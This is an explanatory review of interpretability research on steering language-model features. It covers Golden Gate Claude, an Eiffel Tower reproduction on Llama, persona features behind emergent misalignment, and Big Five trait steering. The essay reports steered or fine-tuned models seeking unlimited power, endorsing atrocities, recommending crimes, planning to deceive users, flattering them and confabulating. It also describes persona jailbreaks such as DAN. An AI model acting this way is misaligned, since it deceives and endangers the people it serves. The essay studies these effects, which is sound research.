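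The most informative record is probably *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), a long transcript that a user posted on 24 May. When the user asked why the model was obsessed with the bridge, it denied being obsessed. When the user asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied doing so and said its first message had only described views of the iconic bridge "from my perspective".

The user then proposed a game in which the model must not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model agreed, but soon wrote that it would try to answer "without mentioning the massive bridge this time". When the user pointed out that it had lost, it apologized and tried again, with much the same result. After several attempts it stopped trying and wrote that it would never tire of admiring the bridge. The model could process the instruction and often acknowledged breaking it, but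 could not follow it for long.

UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* uses neuroscientists' terms for this sort of behaviour, listing confabulation (producing false accounts without meaning to deceive), perseveration (returning to one theme after the conversation has moved on) and lack of insight, all with fluent grammar. The terms are useful descriptions, but the list has no diagnostic value because the blogger told Claude 3 Opus that the conversations were an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia, then asked it for a diagnosis.

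All these reports are anecdotes. People post the conversations that amuse them, and nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the model after the demo closed. Without a count of ordinary answers, we can't tell how often the model mentioned the bridge or claimed to be it.

Researchers were also less surprised than the public. Mowshowitz quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who thought much of the excitement came from people who had never seen steering before. Nanda considered the result different from earlier work in degree rather than in kind, although he thought Sonnet was the largest model he had seen anyone steer.

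Stephen Casper, another researcher, was harsher. Before the paper came out, he gave a 95% probability that it would include experiments turning a few cherry-picked, interpretable features up or down, and afterwards he complained of "streetlight demos". Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard. A member of the team had assured him that there was no cherry-picking, and he noted that the team had published 3,000 randomly chosen features. That is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether typical features are interpretable. But the random features were published with the texts that activate them, not with steering results, so they don't show how often clamping a typical feature produces anything as striking as Golden Gate Claude.

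### Did the model take on an identity?

Of the four effects that people call adopting a persona, the first, a change of subject, clearly occurred, since the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. It kept the assistant persona, at least in riceissa's conversation. Asked twice who it was, it said both times that it was Claude, an AI created by Anthropic. A change in traits is harder to judge. The model sounded more enthusiastic, but only about the bridge, so the enthusiasm may just be part of the change of subject.

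The best reason to take the model's claim to be the bridge seriously is that it contradicts something the model normally says about itself. If clamping had only made the model bring up the bridge more often, it could have answered that it has no physical form but would like to be the bridge if it had one.

The model also spoke in this first-person manner when it wasn't asked directly what it was. When riceissa asked how it was doing, it replied that it had been a bit concerned about the morning fog, but that the skies had cleared and it was enjoying the marine winds. The reply never named the bridge, but the model spoke as though it were on the bay, which is more than we would expect if the clamp only inserted mentions of a landmark.

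The alternative explanation is that the model uses bridge content for whatever a question asks it to supply. It suggests the toll as something to buy with $10, and "Golden Gate" as a name in answer to a question about a pelican. "What is your physical form?" calls for a physical object, and the bridge is the obvious candidate.

This account also explains why "who are you?" got a different answer. Post-training strongly reinforces a chat model's reply to that question, so the model still called itself Claude and only later in the answer said that it was particularly fascinated by the bridge.

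I find the second account more convincing, mainly because the model's answers are inconsistent. If it had taken on the identity of the bridge, its name, body and location should all have agreed. In riceissa's transcript, the model is called Claude and says it has no physical form. When later asked where it is, it describes the bridge from the outside, placing itself on the Pacific coastline with the Golden Gate Bridge rising to the west. If a persona is a set of characteristics that persists across what one speaker says, these answers don't show one.

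There is little evidence on either side, though. The transcript is a single conversation, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't state the clamp strength used in the demo. The demo may have used a weaker clamp than the paper, which set the feature to 10 times its maximum activation, and a stronger clamp might have displaced "Claude" as well.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment, because Sonnet's weights are private. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried something similar with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose weights are public. He wanted to make it as obsessed with the Eiffel Tower as Claude had been with the bridge. As far as he knew, no one had publicly reproduced the demo in the eighteen months since it closed.

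Louapre took his SAEs from an earlier project on "misaligned persona" features and searched them on Neuronpedia. The model has 32 layers, and the published SAEs cover seven of them. He chose layer 15 because researchers generally expect middle layers to hold more abstract concepts. That layer had only one feature clearly about the Eiffel Tower, and its highest observed activation was 4.77.

His first trials showed that the useful range of strengths was narrow and depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by presenting itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 it answered the same question with repetitive gibberish. For a request for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, apart from perhaps a vague leaning towards French food and culture, while at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower.

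To go beyond impressions, Louapre borrowed a scoring method from *AxBench*, the comparison of steering methods by Wu and colleagues. A separate language model, GPT-OSS, graded each answer as 0, 1 or 2 on whether it referred to the Eiffel Tower, whether it was a reasonable response to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. He then combined the three grades into their harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \frac{1}{s_3}}$$

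The harmonic mean is 0 if any grade is 0. An ordinary average would make the untouched model look best, because its scores of about 2 for fluency and 2 for following instructions would outweigh its 0 for never mentioning the tower.

Louapre first added the feature's unit-length decoder direction at strengths from 0 to about 14, and tested each strength on 50 general instructions. The length of Llama's residual stream vector grows with depth and is roughly 15 at layer 15, so we can express the strengths in both usual units, as absolute lengths or as fractions of that vector's length.

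| Strength | Multiple of the feature's maximum | Share of the vector's length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below 1× | Below a third | Much the same as the unsteered model |
| 5 to 10 | 1× to 2.1× | A third to two-thirds | The tower appears, while fluency and instruction-following fall abruptly |
| 8.5 | 1.8× | 57% | Best harmonic mean, about 0.45 |
| Above 10 | Above 2.1× | Above two-thirds | Fewer mentions of the tower, and increasingly strings like "E E E E" |

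Even the best setting, a strength of 8.5, was not very good. On a further 400 instructions, with longer answers, it averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores, averaged over all answers, was only 0.44. Any answer without a zero has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so this average implies that at least 56% of the answers scored zero on at least one count. The steered model was therefore less dependable than the separate averages suggest.

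For comparison, Louapre ran the unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. It scored 1.67 on the same measure, nearly four times the steered model's score. But he noticed that the prompted model seemed to mention the tower just to satisfy the instruction, without really working it into its answers.

### Clamping, repetition and extra features

Louapre then kept the strength at 8.5 and clamped the feature instead of adding its direction. The model mentioned the tower more, and the other scores did not get worse. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on two Gemma models, and Louapre suggests that the model or the concept may explain the difference.

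He offers two explanations for the improvement. Clamping may stop the activation from climbing too high once the model has started writing about the tower. It may also overcome "suppressor" features that counteract the steering. He leans towards the second explanation because clamping improved mentions of the tower but not fluency.

If his clamp follows the formula for the Sonnet experiments, it adds (*c* − *f*)**d**. Since *f* is never negative, the clamp never pushes harder than adding *c***d** does, and it pushes less on tokens where the feature is already active. This counts against the suppressor explanation and fits the first one better, although avoiding excessive activations should have helped fluency too. The cause of the improvement is still unclear.

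Part of the remaining trouble was repetition. He reduced it by lowering the temperature, which makes the model favour likely tokens more heavily, and adding a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens it has already used. Together, these changes made the answers more fluent and more responsive without reducing mentions of the tower. Wu and colleagues had decided against a repetition penalty in their tests because using one often doesn't resemble normal use.

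Finally, Louapre steered several features at once. He found 19 that were unambiguously about the tower, spread over all seven layers, and kept the eight in layers 11 to 23. There were too many combinations of eight strengths to try them all, so he used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next settings to try. Steering two features, and then all eight, did only marginally better than steering one. Fluency and instruction-following improved, but mentions of the tower fell slightly.

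Louapre's result is only weak evidence against the suggestion that a single clamp has to be so strong because it leaves related features switched off. If that were the reason, turning on several features together should have helped more than it did. But all eight of his features represented the tower itself, and he suspects that they were redundant. He deliberately excluded the other features that normally accompany the concept, such as those for Paris or for landmarks, and these are the ones the suggestion is about. The optimization was also noisy enough that it could have missed a better combination.

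### How much tuning was behind the original?

Louapre's experiment confirms the basic result in a small open model, where one SAE feature is enough to make the model bring up a landmark in unrelated answers and sometimes describe itself as that landmark. It also makes the original demo look harder to produce. He had to search over steering strengths, switch from adding the feature to clamping it, and change the sampling settings, and the result still worked much less well than a one-paragraph prompt.

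He was puzzled that Anthropic could clamp features at 5 to 10 times their maximum activation and still get coherent text. On Llama, that would mean strengths of roughly 25 to 50, and anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. He wondered whether Sonnet's size or a particularly suitable feature made the difference.

Measuring the clamp in multiples of a feature's maximum might explain much of the gap. The Eiffel Tower feature's maximum of 4.77 is about a third of the length of the residual stream vector, so ten times the maximum would be more than three times that length. If the bridge feature's maximum in Sonnet was only 6% of the vector's length, ten times the maximum would be 60%, close to the 57% that worked best on Llama. Anthropic has not published the bridge feature's maximum as a share of the vector's length, but the two experiments may have used pushes of similar relative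 size.

Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many features or strengths it tried before settling on the public version. It had to do some searching, because useful strengths vary from feature to feature. Golden Gate Claude is best seen as an example of what a well-chosen clamp can do, and Louapre's average scores are probably a better guide to what someone trying this at home should expect.

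The reproduction tells us less about whether such a model takes on an identity. Louapre's scores come from general instructions, and the grade for mentioning the tower does not distinguish a model that recommends a visit from one that claims to be made of iron. The most relevant evidence is his early trial at a strength of 8, where the model described itself as a metal structure but gave nearly ordinary business advice. A model can evidently claim to be the tower without filling every answer with tower content. But "Who are you?" can be answered with a single noun, so even weak steering may be enough to change the answer. Testing whether the model had taken on an identity would require a wider set of questions about the model itself, repeated at each strength.

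Louapre also describes outputs in which the model seems to correct itself, such as "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." He proposes searching the activations just before the "No" for features that counteract the steering. Whatever the mechanism, a model that corrects itself like this still has some access to its usual self-description during steering.

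## Can clamping change a model's character, and not only its subject?

Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge at every opportunity, but in the most detailed transcript it still called itself Claude. A bridge may be a poor test of whether clamping can change a model's character, because it has no character to take on. Features for people, personality traits and fictional villains are a fairer test.

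Most of the evidence on traits and villains comes from additive steering, which matches a clamp wherever the feature is off.

### Features for named people

Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs include features for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln and Amelia Earhart, each active on text about that person. The Lincoln feature's label gives little reason to expect that clamping the feature would make the model speak as Lincoln.

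Most text about Lincoln is by someone else. In a history essay, for example, a mention of him is followed by more of the historian's prose. If the clamp does what the label suggests, it should make Lincoln a more likely topic, much as the transit clamp did for bridges. To speak as Lincoln, the model would also have to use the first person, write like a nineteenth-century lawyer and show no knowledge of anything after April 1865. Clamping the feature might produce some of this, since the training data surely includes Lincoln's speeches and novels in which he talks. But we can't tell from the label whether the feature distinguishes his own words from words about him.

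This argument isn't decisive, because Sonnet claimed to be a bridge even though almost nobody writes in the voice of one. Clamping the Lincoln feature strongly enough might well make a model say "I am Abraham Lincoln", but that answer alone would be weak evidence that the model was impersonating him.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that clamps a feature for a real person and then counts how often the model speaks as that person. A good test would include questions that a shallow impression would fail, such as asking Lincoln what he thinks of the telephone.

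### Praise and secrecy

The closest examples from Templeton and colleagues involve traits. Clamping a feature for sycophantic praise made the model gush over "stop and smell the roses", a saying the user claimed to have invented. When a feature for secrecy was turned up, the model planned to lie to the user and keep a secret while reasoning in a scratchpad.

Flattery and deceit are character traits, unlike being a bridge. But the praise feature is active on gushing compliments, so clamping it may only make such compliments more likely when a user asks for an opinion. The secrecy example has the same weakness as Sonnet's claim to be a bridge. A scratchpad is a place for plans, so when secrecy is turned up, a plan to keep something secret is an obvious thing for the model to write. We also don't know whether the flattering model would be too lenient about a bad business plan, or whether the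 secretive one would withhold information when asked a direct question.

Researchers at OpenAI instead started with models whose character had already changed and looked for the features behind the change.

### The toxic persona feature

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice has the same effect. After GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers about car maintenance, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

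The puzzle is why lessons in bad car maintenance should teach a model to recommend bank robbery. To find out, the team compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions of the model on 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers, and pass their activations through the same SAE. (It had 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.)
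2. Subtract each feature's average activation before fine-tuning from its average afterwards, and rank the features by the increase.
3. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, at 0.4 times the typical length of the activation vector.
4. Take the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, keep the strongest setting that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

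The team focused on the ten features with the strongest effects. Each feature's number is its rank in step 2, averaged over nine misaligned models. Feature 10 therefore had the tenth-largest increase in activation, but it steered the model towards misalignment more strongly than any other.

Adding feature 10's direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misaligned answers. The steered model's answer to a prompt offering one wish was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Its design for a religion included ritual sacrifice and fearful followers. Its answer to a question about which historical events it would change was to enslave and execute more Native Americans and make a fortune from furs.

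Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice would activate this feature. They turned feature 10 up in the original model and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each training set. Its loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce loss by turning up a feature that already exists, which may also make the model act villainously outside the subject of that advice.

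Their name for feature 10 is the "toxic persona" feature. They argue that it represents a simulated character with consistent traits, as opposed to any one trait, and they give five kinds of evidence:

- In the pretraining text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.
- In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.
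- Among jailbreaks, it is most active on those that describe a rule-breaking character for the model to play.
- Steered answers sound like a comically evil character.
- Its decoder direction favours words about killing, attacks and executions.

Judging by their labels, the Lincoln feature responds to a topic, while feature 10 responds to how a certain kind of person talks.

For the third item, the team collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones, and had another model pick out the "persona jailbreaks". They then used feature 10's peak activation alone to tell these apart from the other prompts. It scored 0.96 against ordinary prompts and 0.93 against other jailbreaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second score is more informative because both groups are jailbreaks, so a general response to jailbreaks can't explain it.

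However, the sorting model checked only for *transgressive* personas. There was no control group of prompts for pleasant characters, such as a patient piano teacher. Feature 10 may therefore respond to descriptions of nasty speakers rather than to personas in general. The violent vocabulary in the fifth item also fits a feature for toxic content at least as well as one for a character.

The pretraining examples for feature 10 come from very different speakers. They include German airmen laughing about the mansions they shot up, a satirist praising Texas, and a report on the year's most sexist public comments. If the feature represents a character, it is a stock villain rather than a particular one.

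Some of the evidence for a persona doesn't depend on an SAE. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions of the reasoning model o3-mini to give bad answers. In its written reasoning, the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained versions sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", AntiGPT, or DAN ("Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak character) instead. This would be odd if the training had only taught them false information.

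### Four open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar search on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on *good* advice in the same field, rather than with the original model, so that features which respond only to medicine or law would cancel out. They then read the labels of the 200 features with the largest increases in each field and the 200 with the largest decreases, and picked about 30 per model. They looked for themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm, and for opposing themes such as refusals and safety advice.

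They then steered models that had been behaving well. In each test, a model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. As in the OpenAI study, no more than 10% of answers could be incoherent.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Label of the best one | Misaligned answers, best feature | Misaligned answers, worst fine-tuned model |
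|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column gives the highest rate in any of the three fields (medicine, law and security). The paper's summary gives slightly lower maximum rates for Llama and Qwen, which would put steering just ahead of fine-tuning on Llama.

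The 62% figure is an outlier. The next feature on the Gemma 3 list reached 12.5%, and four-fifths of the hand-picked features didn't cause misalignment at all. Choosing features by their labels still helped. On Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the team also steered 50 random features per model from the same lists. At its best setting, the average random feature produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones.

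Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniacal declarations cut the misaligned model's rate to about 1% in all three fields. Subtracting Gemma 3's jailbreak persona feature worked less consistently, reducing the rate from 35% to 5% in the medical model and from 27% to 6% in the security model, but only from 25% to 16% in the legal one. The features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across the three fields. This is hard to explain if misaligned models all adopt the same toxic persona and each of these features controls it.

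### Where the villains come from

Vetter and colleagues also asked what kind of text these features come from. The four models' training data is not public, so they used a million web documents from an open collection, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation and read the highest-ranked ones.

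Villains came up repeatedly, often in fan-site descriptions of fictional characters. Other documents dealt with domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who described the harm they did as self-defence. The top documents for the features related to sarcasm, by contrast, covered all sorts of topics and shared only a tone of irony or mockery.

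The ranking shows which documents activate a feature, but not whether such documents created it. As a partial check, the team fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for one of its features. The feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases.

Yet training on human-written documents of this kind did not make the models reliably misaligned. For three of the features, the team had a language model clean up the retrieved documents and turn them into answers to suitable questions. The highest misalignment rate after training on these was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, Gemma 3 reached a misalignment rate of 10.4% after training on them, with under 10% of its answers incoherent. Training on questions and answers inspired by random documents led to a rate of only 4.0%, so the villainous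 content mattered as well as the format.

The team tentatively suggests that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one, and that short answers in an assistant's format do this efficiently. I think this also helps with the Lincoln problem. A model can learn a great deal about villains from fan sites without ever answering a user as one. Steering may get around this because it changes the activations while the assistant is writing its reply, so the feature's effect appears in the assistant's own voice. If so, even a feature learned entirely from text *about* a character could affect how the assistant speaks, although it's unclear from this how much of the character would come through.

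### One villain, or several kinds of bad answer?

If feature 10 represents a whole character, turning it up should produce that character's other habits too. Wang and colleagues tested this on a wider set of questions, sorted by type of misbehaviour. Turning up feature 10 led to more recommendations to break the law but not to more factual errors. This is compatible with the feature representing a character, since a villain can still know the facts. A feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

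The fine-tuned models are more of a problem for the idea, because each had its own mix of misbehaviour and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction. Most of the ten features that most strongly caused misalignment in GPT-4o describe ways of writing: six relate to sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews and understatement, and three to fiction or first-person narrative.

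The results on Gemma 2 also suggest several separate effects. Clamping each of its three strongest features produced a different kind of answer to the same question. The answers were a fantasy of the whole world worshipping the speaker, a set of rules for men and women, and a call for a mass movement.

Some features became *less* active in the misaligned models. Turning up one of them, a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty, reduced misaligned answers in the medical version of Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.3%. Perhaps politeness is part of the assistant persona, and turning it up brings back the rest. But it could also be that politely hedged answers rarely sound malicious enough to score below 30. We can't tell from the scores whether the model's character changed or only its tone.

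Both studies also used questions that leave plenty of room for villainous answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Some of the 44 questions in the OpenAI study were more ordinary (one asks for help with a hangover), but a consistent character should also be apparent when the model writes a recipe or a cover letter.

Even so, these features do more than change the subject. The steered GPT-4o expressed the same desire for power in its responses about a wish, a religion and a revised history, although these have no topic in common. Gemma 3 also took on a recognisable voice and called itself a "harmful assistant", but it had no new name or life story, and it sometimes added that its cruel suggestions were hypothetical. I'd describe this as the assistant with a villain's motives and manner, which is closer to a strong shift in traits than to a new identity.

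### Steering the Big Five

Ordinary personality is harder to recognise than villainy, which makes it less convenient to study. Psychologists often describe it with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for one feature for each trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model.

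The researchers had a language model write 500 pairs of sentences for each trait. The sentences in each pair described the same situation and differed only in the person's reaction. After a friend's break-up, for example, the agreeable speaker offers warmth and hope, while the disagreeable one sticks to practical realities. The researchers picked out the features that were active much more often on one side, steered the model with each of them at several strengths, and kept those that moved its answers steadily in the expected direction.

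The second step needed human judges. In a trial with 723 candidate features, a language model accepted 286, a panel of three psychologists accepted 138, and both accepted 103. Using the language model alone would have let through 183 features that the psychologists rejected.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test for language models. Each question describes a situation and offers four responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. The score is the share of valid answers that choose a "high" response. They steered the model by adding or subtracting the feature at 5 times its maximum activation.

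| Trait | Unsteered | Feature added | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 78% | 63% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 90% | 83% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% | 10% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% | 52% |

Neuroticism and extraversion moved a lot, and openness barely moved. The model remained usable throughout, with at least 94% of its answers valid.

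The table covers only the trait the team was trying to change, so we can't use it to check whether changing one trait also changed others, such as whether the extraversion feature made the model less conscientious. The team instead gave the steered models a test of social skills and argued that the side effects match what psychologists find in people.

Some of the score changes do match the trait being steered. With extraversion turned up, the score for expressive skill rose from 0.45 to 0.52, while detail management fell from 0.50 to 0.41 and impulse regulation from 0.56 to 0.44. But the match is looser than the team suggests. They report that agreeableness improved anger management and ethical competence, and that openness produced a pronounced improvement in creative skill, yet all three scores were identical to those of the unsteered model. Extraversion also reduced ethical competence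 from 0.46 to 0.36, which is hard to see as a natural consequence of being sociable. Some categories seem to contain very few questions. The three scores for artistic skill are exactly what 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13 would give, in which case a difference of two answers looks like a large effect.

In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) worked on the same model with a different SAE. They steered groups of features and judged free text instead of multiple-choice answers. They generated 12,000 social media posts that expressed each trait to different degrees. For each trait, they ranked features by how much their activation differed between the high and low posts, then amplified some and suppressed others. They searched for the number of features and the steering strengths that best balanced expressing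 the trait against keeping the model's score on a general knowledge test. Extraversion needed only 9 features amplified and 4 suppressed, while conscientiousness needed 18 and 21.

Language models and people then compared steered journal entries with unsteered ones and chose which showed more of the trait. A result counted as correct only if the judges chose the steered text more than 80% of the time.

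| Trait | Correct, language model judges | Correct, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

Spill-over is unresolved here too. Courtis and Hu expect steering one trait to affect others, partly because SAE features don't correspond neatly to the Big Five, but they leave measuring this to future work.

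### Can a personality test detect a character?

In both studies, openness was hard to shift and neuroticism was easy. The results differ sharply for conscientiousness, which was the clearest success in free text but hardly moved on the questionnaire. The studies used different features and layers, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The questionnaire score also had little room to rise, because the unsteered model already chose conscientious answers 87% of the time. The scoring method may matter too.

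One diary entry from the model steered towards conscientiousness describes sitting with coffee and staring at "spreadsheets and spreadsheets", as if it were therapy. A judge looking for conscientiousness would probably choose this entry over an ordinary one, especially since the judges' description of the trait included "work-related experiences". But someone who writes about spreadsheets isn't necessarily organised. The judges may have been rewarding a change of subject rather than character, and the same confusion makes the Golden Gate results hard to interpret.

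Courtis and Hu acknowledge a version of this problem in another of their measures, which compares the steered text with sample texts that express the trait. They note that this measure may not distinguish discussing a trait from showing it. They also warn that a model that produces the language associated with a trait does not necessarily have more of that trait in the psychological sense.

Multiple choice avoids part of the problem because the responses are fixed, so the model can't raise its score by bringing up a topic such as spreadsheets. But wording can still affect the score. The extraversion feature that Zhang and colleagues chose is most active on words such as "energy", "enthusiasm" and "lively". If the extraverted responses are written in livelier language, a model with this feature turned up may choose them for their wording. Rewriting the test so that the outgoing choices sound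 flat and the reserved ones sound lively would help to separate the effect of wording from a change in character.

The conscientiousness feature shows how hard it can be to say what a feature responds to. Full stops made up 86% of the tokens on which it was most active. But it responds to more than punctuation, since it was active on 349 of 500 conscientious sentences in a reworded set and on only 20 of their careless counterparts. It may summarise the meaning of a sentence at the sentence's end. Turning the feature up raised the questionnaire score by only about 3 percentage points.

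A questionnaire score also doesn't show whether the answers come from one consistent character. If a model chooses the extraverted response 66% of the time, it could be playing one mildly outgoing character throughout, or an extravert in some answers and an introvert in the rest. Only the first would count as a persona. To tell the two cases apart, we'd need to know whether the answers fit together and whether the same character appears in tasks that don't look like a personality test.

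### Building a character from many features

A single feature is unlikely to supply the combination of traits that a specific character needs. *DeSRPA* (Tang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a spoken role-play system that steers Qwen3-4B with many features at once. The system uses an optimizer, rather than the features' labels, to find a vector **v** of changes to the feature activations with as few non-zero entries as possible.

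Write **z** for the original activations and **z**′ = **z** + **v** for the changed ones. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}^+$ be the average activations for text that shows a trait strongly and $\boldsymbol{\mu}^-$ the average for text that shows its opposite. The optimizer minimizes

$$L = |\mathbf{z}' - \boldsymbol{\mu}^+|^2 - |\mathbf{z}' - \boldsymbol{\mu}^-|^2 + L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,(|v_1| + |v_2| + \dots + |v_F|)$$

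The first two terms reward moving towards the trait and away from its opposite. $L_{\text{LM}}$ penalizes changes that make the model worse at producing text, and the last term keeps **v** sparse. Expanding the squares simplifies the first two terms:

$$|\mathbf{z}' - \boldsymbol{\mu}^+|^2 - |\mathbf{z}' - \boldsymbol{\mu}^-|^2 = -2\,\mathbf{z}' \cdot (\boldsymbol{\mu}^+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}^-) + \text{constant}$$

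They therefore amount to a push along the difference between the two averages. On their own they would reward an unlimited push, so the other two terms have to limit it. Unlike a single clamp, this method accounts for damage to the text and can spread the change over many features, moving each one a little.

Tang and colleagues trained vectors for 30 narrower aspects of the Big Five personality traits. They set the weights for each character from a database of personality ratings, so each character is a profile of many traits. Personality vectors act at layer 15, and speech-style vectors act at layer 20. A further vector turns on only when the situation calls for it, because even a hot-tempered character isn't angry all the time. The result is closer to a persona than what a clamp held at one value produces.

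The measured benefit of steering is modest. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 372 spoken responses in the roles of 72 film and television characters. The full system scored 0.76 for consistency of personality, and 0.72 without the vectors that steer the language model. The system therefore gets most of its score without steering the text, and the characters' names and histories presumably come from the instructions given to the model.

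The vectors also raised the score for knowledge of the character's world, from 0.77 to 0.81, although a personality vector contains no facts about a film's plot. Staying in character may help the model use facts from its training. Or the judge may score factual accuracy higher when the voice is convincing.

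## How strong can a clamp be before it damages the rest of the model's behaviour?

No single clamp strength is safe for every model and feature. The personality studies mainly measured whether the intended trait changed, but a strong clamp can easily also leave a model unable to do arithmetic, which makes it much less useful. Claude 3 Sonnet kept its scores on two knowledge tests up to a fairly clear limit, while two smaller models lost accuracy at the strengths researchers used to change their behaviour.

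### Why the damage spreads

During training, the later layers learned to process the vectors that ordinary text produces. A strong clamp gives them a vector that may be several times longer than these and point mostly along the clamped direction.

Overlap between features adds to the damage, because pushing the vector along one direction also moves it along every overlapping direction. In the earlier worked example, clamping a feature at ten times its maximum pushed the vector by 19.5. If a neighbouring feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the clamped one, the vector moves 0.3 × 19.5 = 5.85 along the neighbour's direction. If the neighbour's maximum is also 2, this is nearly three times the highest value ordinary text produces. Where the cosine is negative, the clamp pushes the other feature down, and the model may have needed that feature.

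A cosine of 0.3 is realistic for close neighbours. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured the average overlap between features and their nearest neighbours in four small or medium-sized models. It was 0.39 in GPT-2 small, 0.37 in Pythia-70M, 0.26 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.18 in Gemma 2 2B.

Most pairs of features overlap much less than this, but an SAE has tens of thousands of features, and a stronger push affects more of them. If we push the vector by a small amount *α* along the direction **d**, the activation of some feature *j* in a later layer changes by roughly

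$$\Delta a_j \approx \alpha\,(\mathbf{g}_j \cdot \mathbf{d})$$

Here $\mathbf{g}_j$ is the gradient for feature *j*, the same kind of sensitivity vector that attribution uses. Doubling the push doubles each of these changes, so more features change enough to affect the model's behaviour. Like attribution, the formula is unreliable when the push is strong enough to make a model claim to be a bridge.

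### Why there is a useful range

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a mathematical explanation of why steering works at all, based on a very simplified language model. The model turns the vector for a text into scores for the next token in a single linear step, and is assumed to have learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. They steer it by taking the average vector for texts about a concept, subtracting the average for other texts, and adding *α* times the difference.

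Under these assumptions, the steered probability of a token *z* is proportional to

$$p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where *p*(*z*) is its probability without steering. *M*(*z*) is the average log-probability of the token after texts about the concept, minus its average after the other texts. It is high for tokens that the concept makes more likely.

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a token's probability rises only while its *M* is above the average *M* of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises as steering gets stronger. Suppose that without steering, the next word in a recipe is "butter" with a probability of 90%, "water" with 9% and "bridge" with 1%, and that their *M* values are 0, 1 and 2. At *α* = 2, the probabilities become 42.6%, 31.5% and 25.9%. At *α* = 4, they become 2.5%, 13.8% and 83.7%. "Water" first gains probability from "butter" and then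 loses it to "bridge".

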